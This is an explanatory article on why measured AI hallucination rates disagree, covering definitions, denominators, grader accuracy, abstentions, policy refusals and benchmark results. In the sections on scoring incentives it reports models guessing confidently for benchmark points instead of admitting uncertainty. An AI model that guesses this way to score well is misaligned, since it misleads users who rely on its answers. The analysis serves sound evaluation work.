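# Why measured AI hallucination rates disagree, and how to make them comparable

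## What a hallucination rate measures

A language model is a computer program that learns patterns from a very large body of text and then writes new text. Researchers call it a hallucination when the model states as fact something that is false or that the document it had to work from does not support. A hallucination rate is the share of a model's output that a person or another program labels as hallucination.

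Published hallucination rates for the same model can differ widely. Vectara, a company that sells hallucination-detection software and keeps a public leaderboard, reported a rate of 13.6% for Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, reported 88% on its own benchmark, AA-Omniscience (*Gemini 3 Pro*, 2025). In Vectara's test the model summarises an article it is given, while in AA-Omniscience it answers hard factual questions from memory. Vectara divides the number of flagged summaries by the number of summaries the model produced, whereas Artificial Analysis divides the number of wrong answers by the number of questions the model did not get fully right.

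Both figures are valid, but they aren't interchangeable. The results have since changed. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, in use since October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. But the formula is the same as before, and a different model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, has the most correct answers, at 79%.

### Unfaithful or untrue

The term "hallucination" came to language models from computer vision, where it originally had a positive meaning. According to *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022), it referred to filling in detail that a coarse or damaged image lacked. Text-generation researchers later used it for a type of error. Ji and colleagues give the standard definition as generated content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content".

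The last three words of that definition matter because the systems of the time mostly turned one text into another. They summarised an article, translated a sentence, or wrote a match report from a table of scores, so a reader could always check the output against a source. Ji and colleagues call output that contradicts the source an intrinsic hallucination. For example, the source dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2019 and the summary gives 2021. An extrinsic hallucination adds a claim that the source neither supports nor refutes, and that may well be true. For example, the source discusses trials of a COVID-19 vaccine without mentioning China, and the summary adds that China has started trials.

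*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez et al., 2020) examined one-sentence summaries of news articles and found hallucinations of one kind or the other in more than 70% of them. Most were additions, and over 90% of the additions were wrong. So in 2020 it made little practical difference whether one counted everything the source did not support or only what was false.

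That convenience has probably gone. In *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), human annotators marked up summaries by ten later models, using a separate label, "benign", for additions that the passage does not support but that world knowledge, common sense or reasoning does. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about a fifth of the summaries contained nothing worse than a benign addition. The sample consisted of hard cases, on which automatic detectors had disagreed, so this share does not apply to ordinary summaries, but it shows that a capable model can produce enough true additions to change a measured rate.

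Faithfulness and factual correctness are separate properties. An output is faithful if a supplied document or reference answer supports everything in it. It is factually correct if its specific claims are true of the world, regardless of the supplied text.

Suppose a test asks what year the Eiffel Tower opened, the reference answer is "1889", and a model replies, "It opened in 1889, in Paris." The reply is factually correct, but by the standard of faithfulness it is a hallucination, because nothing in the reference supports "in Paris". The two standards give different results only for this true extra detail. A reply of "in 1889, in Lyon" or "in 1899" would fail both, and "1889" alone would pass both.

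Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) formalise this in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* by breaking an answer into claims. Their faithfulness rule labels the answer a hallucination if the reference does not support every claim. Their factual-correctness rule does so if any claim contradicts the reference, or is specific enough to check and turns out to be untrue. Because the second condition counts only untrue claims, the factual rule accepts "in Paris". But the first condition keeps part of the faithfulness rule, so when the reference is wrong, a true answer that contradicts it still counts as a hallucination. Bao and colleagues give an example of a true statement that fails in this way. If a passage states that water has a smell, a summary that calls water odourless is a hallucination in their sense, because the summariser's job was to report the passage.

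### When there is no document

Most people now ask chatbots questions without attaching anything, so the old definition has no source to refer to. One response is to count any false statement of fact as a hallucination. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) rejects this and defines hallucination as inconsistency with the model's training data or the user's input. It treats truth about the world as a separate matter, which it calls factuality.

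In one of Bang and colleagues' examples, a user asks a model in late 2024 when the latest Summer Olympics took place. The model's training data end in September 2023, and it gives the Tokyo Games of 2021. The answer is false because it is out of date, but it agrees with the training data, so they don't count it as a hallucination. In another example, the user supplies a document that says the 2024 Games took place on Mars, and asks where they took place according to the document. A model that answers "Paris" has hallucinated because its answer contradicts the document, even though the Games did take place in Paris.

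Distinguishing hallucinated answers from outdated ones has some merit because the remedies differ. A model can hallucinate less by learning to decline questions it lacks the knowledge to answer, whereas a model with outdated knowledge needs newer documents. But the distinction has considerable drawbacks. Bang and colleagues do not count a statement as hallucination if any part of the training data supports it, so a model that repeats a popular myth from the web is not hallucinating by their definition. Outsiders also seldom have the training data to check against. The HalluLens tests get around this by assuming that most advanced models have trained on Wikipedia, and by asking about things that do not exist, such as an imaginary bookshop in Hong Kong. The distinction also matters little to someone who wants to know where the last Olympics were.

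Bang and colleagues also keep the word "extrinsic" but change its meaning. In the survey by Ji and colleagues, an extrinsic hallucination is an addition that the source document can neither confirm nor refute, and it may be true. In HalluLens, it is content inconsistent with the training data. A reader who sees an "extrinsic hallucination rate" has to find out which definition it uses.

Isabelle Augenstein and colleagues argued for a similar separation in 2024, according to the short history in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026). They judged factuality against an outside authority, and hallucination against the evidence that the model should have used. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) instead leaves the choice of reference open. It defines hallucination as a mistaken picture of some reference world that shows in the output, and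 it requires anyone who uses the word to specify three things beforehand: what the reference world is, which inputs the model could see, and which source prevails when sources conflict. In the Mars example, "Paris" is a hallucination if the document prevails and a correct answer if the real world does. The definition is incomplete until the user specifies these things, but for somebody who wants to compare two rates, it is more useful than another fixed definition would be.

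### Does an error have to be confident?

Definitions also differ over whether an error counts when the model hedges it. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2025), in *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking*, count a statement as a hallucination only if the model makes it without qualifying language. Their definition is broad about content, covering any such statement that a qualified expert judges incoherent, incorrect or merely unverified. A true sentence with an inadequate citation could therefore count.

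Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, likewise reserve "hallucination" for confident errors, because a flat assertion lacks the cue to check that readers get from "I am not sure, but maybe". They reviewed the text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025, and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. In a survey of 24 first authors, 23 agreed that one should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four reported having done so in their own work.

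The difference affects scoring. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) classifies a response as "not attempted" only when it gives no answer. A wrong figure followed by "but I may be mistaken" would presumably be graded as incorrect and raise the model's hallucination rate. Kim and colleagues classify such a response as an expression of uncertainty.

Taken literally, however, their own labelling rule can count a case as a hallucination even when the model has stated nothing false. The rule requires putting each question to the model in about ten different wordings. If the original answer is not correct but some rewording produces the correct one, the case is a "semantic illusion", one of their two kinds of hallucination. If no wording produces the correct answer and the model never expresses doubt, it is a "confabulation", the other kind. So if a model replies "I don't know"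 to the original question and answers a rewording correctly, the case counts as a semantic illusion.

"Confabulation" also has a wider use. In medicine, it means producing false memories without intending to deceive. *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs* (2024) reports the argument that the term suits language models better than "hallucination" does, because hallucinating requires the ability to perceive. The US standards body NIST has adopted "confabulation". A confabulation rate in NIST's sense would cover confident false statements in general, whereas Kim and colleagues use the term only for errors that persist through every rewording they try.

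### Five choices behind a rate

Every hallucination rate is a fraction that depends on five choices its publisher makes: the prompts given to the model; the case definition (a term borrowed from epidemiology), which is the written rule for what counts as a hallucination; the unit of count, which is the thing that gets labeled; the denominator, which is the total to divide by; and the grader that assigns the labels. Changing any of them can change the rate even if the model stays the same.

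Data from Valjakka and colleagues show that hallucination rates depend on the prompts. They had the same three small models answer questions from three public collections, and one human annotator checked all the answers under one set of rules. The annotator found hallucinations in 30.3% of the answers to TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, 30.6% for TruthfulQA, which plays on common misconceptions, and 72.3% for HotpotQA, where the model must combine several facts. None of these is the models' true rate, because each applies to a particular kind of question.

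FaithBench's labels allow a direct comparison of case definitions. Annotators marked each doubtful passage in a summary as benign, questionable (people may reasonably differ) or unwanted. GPT-4o hallucinated in 39% of its summaries if only unwanted passages count, 52% if questionable ones count too, and 66% if benign ones are also included. The definition also changes the ranking of the models, moving Claude 3.5 Sonnet from fourth of ten under the narrowest count to a tie for seventh under the widest. All these results come from the same summaries and annotations, although again from hard cases only.

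Even a careful rule of this kind produces only a yes or a no, and Reiter (2025), in *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, objects that this is too crude for real use. In a summary of a medical consultation, wrongly recording that the patient was vomiting is a serious error. Wrongly recording that the patient's wife was vomiting will probably not affect the patient's care, but a plain rate gives both errors the same weight.

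A hallucination rate can be calculated per claim, sentence, citation, response or conversation. If a hundred summaries contain ten claims each, and twenty of the thousand claims are false, the rate per claim is 2%. The rate per summary is 20% if each false claim is in a different summary, but 2% if all twenty are in just two summaries. Bao and colleagues count by summary and give each one the worst label that any passage in it received. Valjakka and colleagues count by answer, and a wrong detail counts against an answer even if its main point is correct. Under rules like these, a longer response has more chances to fail, so a model that writes long responses may look worse than one that writes short responses with the same error rate per claim.

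The denominator is the detail most easily lost when others repeat a hallucination rate. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that Gemini 3 Pro answered 53% of the AA-Omniscience questions correctly. The 88% hallucination rate applies only to the 47% it did not get fully right, so the model gave a wrong answer to about 41% of all questions, which is still poor but much lower than 88%. The same article describes the rate as the share of false responses among all incorrect attempts, which, taken literally, is always 100%. Another news article, *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, defines it as incorrect answers divided by total answers and gives an accuracy of 54%. The rate could not be 88% under that definition, because a model that answers 54% of questions correctly can get at most 46% wrong.

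The grader may be a human expert, a purpose-built detector, or a judge model, which is a general language model instructed to mark other models' output. People use automated graders because there is so much to grade. Vectara's test set, for example, has over 7,700 articles, and every model on the leaderboard summarises them. But a grader makes errors, and it may also apply a different definition from the one the benchmark's makers intended, as Valjakka and colleagues found when they checked several judge models against human labels.

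### Measuring the grader

Assessing a grader means comparing it with a reference standard, the best available way of deciding whether an output is a hallucination. The standard is usually careful labelling by people. The comparison yields four counts. In the invented example below, a judge model has graded 200 answers that experts also labelled.

| | Experts: hallucination | Experts: no hallucination | Total |
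|---|---|---|---|
| Judge model flags | 32 | 16 | 48 |
| Judge model passes | 8 | 144 | 152 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

Prevalence is the true share of hallucinations in the set, here 40 out of 200, or 20%. Sensitivity is the share of true hallucinations that the grader flags, here 32 out of 40, or 80%. Specificity is the share of sound answers that the grader passes, here 144 out of 160, or 90%. Some authors instead report the false-negative rate, which is one minus sensitivity, and the false-positive rate, which is one minus specificity.

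With this judge model, the reported rate would be 48 out of 200, or 24%. This is higher than the prevalence because the judge's 16 false alarms outnumber the 8 hallucinations it missed.

Kappa measures how well two graders agree, corrected for the agreement expected by chance. The judge and the experts agree on 176 of the 200 answers, or 88%. If the judge had flagged 24% of the answers at random and the experts 20%, they would still have agreed on 65.6%, mostly by passing the same answers. Kappa divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which here gives (88 − 65.6) / (100 − 65.6), or 0.65. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

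Kappa does not show whether the judge's errors raise or lower the reported rate. If the two kinds of mistake in the table were swapped, the judge would miss 16 hallucinations and raise 8 false alarms. It would still agree with the experts on 88% of the answers, and kappa would fall only to 0.59, but the judge would report a rate of 16% for the same 200 answers.

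## Theory: how unanswered questions change the rate

Even when the grader makes no mistakes, a hallucination rate depends on how its publisher treats unanswered questions. A model can answer a factual question correctly, partly correctly or wrongly. It can also abstain, giving no answer because it lacks the information or has low confidence, or refuse because of a content rule, whether or not it could answer correctly.

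Benchmarks usually sort these five outcomes into fewer than five grades. SimpleQA, a widely used collection of short factual questions from OpenAI, has three: correct, incorrect and not attempted. AA-Omniscience adds a fourth, for partly correct answers. In an example from Jackson and colleagues, the model must give the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, and the reference answer is 24.8. A reply of "25" is partly correct because it is accurate but not precise enough, while "28.0" is incorrect. Neither benchmark separates policy refusals from abstentions. AA-Omniscience's judge model is instructed to grade both as "not attempted", along with empty responses.

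A response can count as an abstention even if it contains a guess. In one example from those instructions, a model says it is not aware of who first proposed a certain thought experiment, then names two philosophers who might have. The judge model has to mark this response as not attempted because of that disclaimer. A guess therefore does not raise a model's hallucination rate if a clear enough disclaimer comes before it.

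### Three denominators

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives SimpleQA results for two smaller OpenAI models, GPT-5-thinking-mini and the older o4-mini. The first three rows below are OpenAI's figures, and the other three are calculated from them by division.

| | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
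| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 26% | 75% |
| Wrong, as a share of attempted questions | 54% | 76% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 33% | 99% |

The models get almost the same number of questions right, but they differ in how often they answer the rest wrongly instead of leaving them unanswered. How much their hallucination rates differ depends on the denominator. o4-mini's rate is about three times that of GPT-5-thinking-mini over all questions, or over those not answered correctly, but only 1.4 times as high over attempted questions.

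Dividing the number of wrong answers by the number of all questions gives the chance that a question of this kind will get a wrong answer. OpenAI uses "rate of hallucination" in this sense. This rate suits someone deciding whether to offer a system to the public, since it covers everything people ask. But it counts an abstention the same as a correct answer, so a model that never answers has a rate of zero.

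Dividing wrong answers by attempted questions gives the chance that an answer is wrong when the model gives one, which matters more to someone already reading an answer. GPT-5-thinking-mini does much worse on this measure because its many abstentions are excluded. Some benchmarks report the complement of this rate as "correct given attempted". A model can improve either figure by answering only the easiest questions, so each means little without the share of questions answered, which Vectara's leaderboard lists as an answer rate.

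AA-Omniscience uses the remaining denominator, all questions not answered correctly. With this denominator, the rate measures the model's behaviour more than the risk to its users. When Jackson and colleagues announced the benchmark, they described the rate as how often a model guesses when it lacks the required knowledge. This is only approximately true, because a lucky guess counts as a correct answer and leaves the denominator. Still, the 99% figure for o4-mini shows that when the model could not produce the right answer, it almost always produced a wrong one, which the 75% figure does not show.

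If there are no partly correct answers, a reader can calculate all three rates from a model's accuracy and any one of them. Without the accuracy, the reader cannot convert one rate into another, and two models may even rank differently from one rate to the next. Jackson and colleagues report an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26% for Claude 4.5 Haiku, and 39% and 64% for Grok 4. Multiplying each hallucination rate by the share of questions not answered correctly shows that Haiku was wrong on about 22% of all questions and Grok 4 on about 39%, so Haiku looks safer by both measures. But if we ignore partly correct answers, about 58% of the answers Haiku gave were wrong, compared with 50% for Grok 4.

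### AA-Omniscience's two scores

AA-Omniscience combines these outcomes in two ways. Let c be the number of correct answers, p the number of partly correct ones, i the number of incorrect ones and a the number of questions not attempted. Then:

Hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

Net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The net score, which the original paper calls the Omniscience Index, runs from −100 to 100 and is positive when correct answers outnumber incorrect ones. A partly correct answer adds nothing to the net score, but it lowers the hallucination rate because it counts in the denominator but not the numerator. The benchmark's prompt tells the model to say when it does not know the answer, and states that this is better than a wrong answer.

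Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest setting has an accuracy of 79% in v1.1, and Artificial Analysis reports a net score of 67 for it. The net score is the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect, so the model must have answered about 12% of all questions wrongly and the remaining 9% partly or not at all. The benchmark's formula then gives a hallucination rate of 12 / 21, or about 57%. Because the published figures are whole numbers, the exact rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 63%.

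Results for two earlier models confirm that the conversion works. On the previous version of the benchmark, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported an accuracy of 67.2% and a hallucination rate of 72.6% for Claude Fable 5.1, and 65.4% and 63.6% for Claude Fable 5. Converting the hallucination rates to shares of all questions shows that Fable 5.1 was wrong on 23.8% and Fable 5 on 22.0%. Both therefore have a net score of 43.4, which matches Artificial Analysis's description of their scores as level.

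Fable 5.2's rate of 57% and Gemini 4 Carbon's rate of 4%, at its medium setting, are percentages of different sets of questions, so they do not show that Fable 5.2 is about fourteen times as prone to error. Fable 5.2's rate covers the roughly 21% of questions that it did not get fully right. Carbon's covers a larger share, because its net score is below the three highest (67, 65 and 64) and, with so few errors, its accuracy cannot exceed about 66%. Carbon therefore gave wrong answers to between 1% and 4% of all questions, compared with 12% for Fable 5.2. Carbon is clearly the more cautious model, but its share of correct answers was also at least 13 percentage points lower.

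A low rate is not evidence that a model knows much, either. LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest rate in v1.1, 8%, and its name indicates that it has only 1.7 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Jackson and colleagues found that accuracy rises with a model's size, so a model this small probably got its low rate mainly by abstaining.

Dividing by the questions not answered correctly also means that the hallucination rate can rise when a model learns more. Suppose Fable 5.2 learned the answers to the 9% of questions that it now answers partly or not at all, and nothing else changed. It would be right on 88% of questions and wrong on the same 12% as before, but its hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 100%, because only wrong answers would remain in the denominator.

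Something like this happened on a smaller scale between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The hallucination rate rose by nine percentage points, while wrong answers as a share of all questions rose by less than two. Even if the number of wrong answers had not changed, the gain in accuracy would have raised the rate from 63.6% to about 67%. A developer who looked only at the hallucination rate would mistake a small deterioration for a considerable one.

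This can affect a ranking. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience v1.1 a 10% weight in the firm's overall Intelligence Index, and one minus the hallucination rate another 5%. Fable 5.2 would currently get about 10 of those 15 points. In the imagined case where it learns the missing answers, it would get only 8.8, despite answering more questions correctly. The net score does not have this defect, since each additional correct answer raises it.

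Jackson and colleagues acknowledge a different limitation of the net score. A model that abstained from every question would score 0, which would have ranked it fourth among the 36 models in their paper. Every model they tested attempted at least 42% of the questions. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version might subtract only half a point for a wrong answer.

### Abstentions and policy refusals

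When a benchmark counts policy refusals as abstentions, a model can lower its hallucination rate without getting better at identifying questions it can't answer correctly. A model that refuses a question about a toxin, for example, may be able to answer it correctly. Suppose a model receives 100 questions, answers 60 correctly and 15 wrongly, abstains on 10, and refuses 15 under a safety rule. A publisher could count the 15 refused questions as not attempted, exclude them, or pass them to a second model. In this invented example, the second model answers 9 of them correctly and 6 wrongly.

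| Treatment of the 15 refusals | Wrong / all questions | Wrong / attempted | Wrong / not correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as not attempted | 15% | 20% | 38% |
| Leave out | 18% | 20% | 60% |
| Pass to a second model | 21% | 23% | 68% |

The rate per attempted question hardly moves, but the one that AA-Omniscience uses nearly doubles.

These choices affect the scores of current models. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing firm Vals AI ran Claude Fable 5 with an option that sent the questions it refused to another model, Claude Opus 4.8. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy was 93.18%, the second-best result. When Vals AI counted the refusals as failures, accuracy fell to 55.56%, in 94th place. Opus 4.8 must therefore have correctly answered more than a third of the questions.

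Artificial Analysis (2026) also let another model take over when it tested Fable 5. This happened in about 8% of tasks across its index, mostly on scientific questions from tests such as AA-Omniscience. The label on Fable 5.2's results in v1.1 shows that the same option was on, so its 79% and 67 may include answers from a different model. This test is appropriate for a customer who uses the product with that option on, but not for a researcher who wants to know how often Fable 5.2 itself guesses.

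### Why guessing pays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026) that scoring affects how models behave as well as how their behavior is measured. Most of them worked at OpenAI. Developers choose training data, methods and finished models partly by benchmark scores. The usual score is accuracy, which gives one point for a correct answer and none for anything else.

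Under that rule, a model should guess whenever it has any chance of being right. If its probability of being right is q, answering earns q points on average, while abstaining earns nothing. A model that has no idea when someone's birthday is still has a 1-in-365 chance with a random date. Over thousands of questions, such guesses add up to a higher score than a more careful model would get. Kalai and colleagues prove more generally that abstaining is never optimal, whatever the model believes about the possible answers, as long as the grader gives abstentions zero and at least one answer full marks.

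To see how common this kind of scoring is, they examined ten evaluations from influential leaderboards. Only WildBench gave any credit for admitting uncertainty, and it gave little. WildBench grades replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. A score of 3 or 4 means the reply does not help in a meaningful way, while a 5 or 6 means the reply is fair but may contain factual errors or hallucinations. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a partly made-up answer.

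Kalai and colleagues also give a reason why models keep meeting questions they cannot answer. It lies in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. Some facts, such as strangers' birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model cannot infer them from similar facts the way it can infer a word's spelling from similar words. For such facts, they prove that the share of false outputs is at least roughly the share of facts that occur exactly once in the training text. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text occur only once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

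Facts that occur only once in the training text matter because they indicate how many facts the text is missing, an idea from a statistical estimator of Alan Turing's. The result holds even if the text contains no errors and includes examples of people saying that they do not know. However, it assumes that the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text, and it applies to models before any training that follows pretraining. Later training can teach a model to abstain, and the incentive argument is about why it has not taught models to do so more often.

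The argument is a plausible but incomplete explanation of why models hallucinate as much as they do. The proof shows which strategy earns the highest accuracy, and the review of benchmarks shows that accuracy is the usual measure, but neither shows how much of the guessing in released models comes from developers' attention to leaderboards. Developers evidently don't all respond equally to the incentive to guess, since OpenAI released GPT-5-thinking-mini, which abstained on half of SimpleQA and so had slightly lower accuracy than its predecessor.

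### Penalties and open rubrics

The traditional remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers, as some school examinations do. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses L points. If a model has probability q of being right, its expected score from answering is q − L(1 − q). This is positive only if q exceeds L / (1 + L), a threshold that Kalai and colleagues call t. With no penalty, the threshold is 0, so the model should always guess. A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, 3 gives 75%, and 9 gives 90%.

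Rewarding abstention creates the same incentive. If a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention t points and a wrong answer nothing, then answering gives a higher expected score than abstaining only if q is greater than t. Subtracting t from every score and dividing by 1 − t converts this scale to the one that penalizes wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues mostly used the version with a reward because it is easier to understand. For example, if abstaining earns 75% of the credit, one should answer only when more than 75% sure.

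AA-Omniscience's net score subtracts 1 point for each wrong answer, so answering raises a model's expected score whenever it is more than 50% sure. With a penalty of 3 points, Fable 5.2's score would fall from 67 to about 43, and Gemini 4 Carbon would overtake it if Carbon's accuracy is above roughly 49%. With a penalty of 9, Fable 5.2 would score about −29, well below the 0 that a model would get by never answering. Fable 5.2 might have abstained more often, though, if the prompt had mentioned such a penalty.

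This is why Kalai and colleagues' main proposal is the open rubric, in which the test question includes the scoring rules for correct answers, errors and abstentions. In a closed rubric, the penalty may exist, but it isn't shown to the model. AA-Omniscience is between the two, because its prompt ranks an abstention above a wrong answer but doesn't specify by how much.

They tested the proposal on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They wanted to know whether each type of scoring would encourage a developer to adopt a simple method for reducing hallucinations, in which the model answers the question twice and then judges whether its two answers are consistent. If they are, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it abstains. Each cell below gives the average score without the consistency check, then with it.

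| Model | Closed rubric, no penalty | Closed rubric, penalty 1 | Open rubric, no penalty | Open rubric, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

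With a closed rubric and no penalty, which is ordinary accuracy, the check lowers every model's score. A developer who selected by accuracy would therefore reject the method, even though it greatly reduces wrong answers. The share of all questions answered wrongly is the accuracy minus the score with a penalty of 1. For GPT-5, wrong answers fall from about 44% to 14% of all questions, from roughly 47% to 25% of attempted questions, and from 86% to 24% of questions not answered correctly.

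With an open rubric, the check raises the score of all four models, both with and without a penalty. The check also helps all four under a closed rubric when there is a penalty, so most of the reversal comes from penalising errors rather than from telling the model about the penalty. In the test with an open rubric and no penalty, the instructions told the model never to abstain, so Kalai and colleagues had it choose the better of its two answers instead. The small gains in that test therefore show the benefit of a second attempt rather than of abstaining.

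Telling the model the penalty does have its own effect, though. Without the consistency check, Grok 4 scored 0.02 when the penalty of 1 was hidden and 0.22 when the prompt stated it. GPT-5 went from 0.05 to 0.18, and the other two models improved by smaller amounts. The models also abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. With stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores without the check, so they would have done better by never answering. A closed rubric shows this overconfidence less clearly, because a model can't adjust its answers to a penalty it hasn't been told about.

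A smaller test in the same article shows most clearly how much the prompt matters. Kalai and colleagues ran SimpleQA again on GPT-5-mini and o4-mini, first without mentioning scoring. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% of questions correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and left 63.2% unanswered. They then gave it the same questions with a prompt saying that only correct answers would earn credit and that it should make its best guess. This time it answered 21.8% correctly and 76.7% incorrectly, and left 1.5% unanswered. By AA-Omniscience's formula, its hallucination rate rose from 25% to 98%.

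Without instructions, o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini (20.6% against 16.0%), but when both had to guess, GPT-5-mini was more accurate (21.8% against 20.2%). GPT-5-mini's earlier abstentions look well judged. When it answered an additional 61.7% of the questions, its accuracy rose by only 5.8 points, so if its other answers stayed about as good as before, fewer than one in ten of the extra guesses were right.

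Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that open rubrics have a drawback, because people rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be before it answers. A test that always states a threshold measures how well a model follows that instruction, and a model that scores well could still guess freely in ordinary conversation. Closed rubrics are closer to real use in this respect. They could also measure how well a model judges from context how serious an error would be, which it doesn't need to do when the threshold is stated. Kalai and colleagues give the examples of a made-up expansion of an acronym, which does little harm, and a false capacity limit for an elevator, which could do a great deal. A closed test would need different penalties for the two, and somebody would have to set them.

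Neither kind of rubric, in the form they tested, gives credit for a hedged answer such as "I would guess 1912". Some benchmarks do ask the model how confident it is. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, reports the gap between the model's stated confidence and its share of correct answers as calibration error. Kalai and colleagues explain why calibration error cannot stand in for a hallucination rate. A model that always stated 0% confidence would have no calibration error if all its answers were false, and the worst possible calibration error if they were all correct.

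## Benchmark tests: how the task changes the rate

AA-Omniscience and SimpleQA give a model a short question and nothing else, so it has to answer from memory. Other benchmarks supply a document, let the model search the web, or continue a conversation over several turns. A model that does well at one of these tasks may do badly at another.

Google ran the same models through separate tests in its FACTS benchmark, so the results can be compared directly. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* lists each model's accuracy.

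| Model | With a document | From memory | With web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% | 83.8% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% | 77.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% | 30.6% | 73.2% |

Claude Opus 4.5 is twice as accurate with a document as from memory, while Gemini 3 Pro is more accurate from memory than with a document. GPT-5 is slightly more accurate than the other two with a document, but about 21 percentage points behind Gemini from memory.

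Subtracting these accuracy scores from 100 does not give hallucination rates. Claude Opus 4.5 did not accurately answer 69.4% of the memory questions, but it may have declined to answer some of them. Hacks/Hackers overlooks this when it reports that Gemini 3 Pro, with an overall accuracy of 68.8%, "gets facts wrong roughly one-third of the time". The overall figure is also a plain average of four tests, including one on describing images. Without that test, Gemini 3 Pro's average would be 76.4%.

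### Answering from memory

In a recall test with short questions, a hallucination is normally an answer that does not match the reference answer. Scores on these tests depend on how obscure the questions are and, as the previous section showed, how often the model abstains. The lowest current rate on AA-Omniscience is 4%.

Some recall tests instead ask for a long answer, and the grader checks each claim in it separately. LongFact does this for a range of topics, and FActScore does it for biographies. In OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*, seven models from the time of GPT-5 had rates from 0.8% to 9.6% on LongFact's two sets of questions, and from 3.7% to 37.7% on FActScore.

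*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) attributes low rates on long-answer tests to their subjects, which are usually well documented on the web. On LongFact, one such test, rates for the GPT-5 family can be as low as about 1% even without a search tool. On the paper's own benchmark, which asks for detailed answers with citations, models from the same family had rates between 54% and 85% without search. The two tests use nearly the same models but differ in their subjects, the detail they require and how they define hallucination.

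### Summarising a supplied document

Vectara's leaderboard measures faithfulness to a document. Vectara gives each model the text of an article and tells it to write a summary using only that text. A detector called the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM) then compares the summary with the article and scores it between 0 and 1. Vectara counts any summary that scores below 0.5 as a hallucination. It leaves out articles that the model declined to summarise.

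In late 2025, Vectara replaced the leaderboard's articles. The old set had about 1,000 short documents, mostly news stories, with a median length of about 217 words. The new one has 7,731, covering subjects such as law, medicine and finance, and about half are what Vectara calls high-complexity text, such as an excerpt from an electronic device's technical manual. Vectara tested some of the same models on both sets, so the change works as a natural experiment.

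The earlier scores below come from Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* as of August 12, 2025. Vectara's announcement of the new leaderboard says only that the reasoning models' rates were above 10%.

| Model | Old articles | New articles |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5 | 1.4% (high reasoning), 4.9% (minimal) | above 10% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.4% | above 10% |
| Grok 4 | 4.8% | above 10% |
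| DeepSeek-R1 | 14.3% (original), 7.7% (May 2025 version) | above 10% |

Rates generally rose, but by very different amounts. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's hardly changed, while GPT-5's at least doubled, and rose at least sevenfold if Vectara used the high reasoning setting both times. The two models also switched order. In August, GPT-5 with high reasoning was 13th and Flash-Lite 44th. A few months later, on the new articles, Flash-Lite had the lowest rate of all models that summarised at least 95% of them, and GPT-5 was not in the top 25.

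Two other reasoning models that were new to the leaderboard, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, also had rates above 10%. The old results do not fit well with the idea that reasoning makes models worse at summarising. On the old articles, GPT-5 did better with high reasoning than with minimal reasoning, and another reasoning model, o3-mini-high, was fourth with a rate of 0.8%. If reasoning does make them worse, it may do so only on long or difficult texts.

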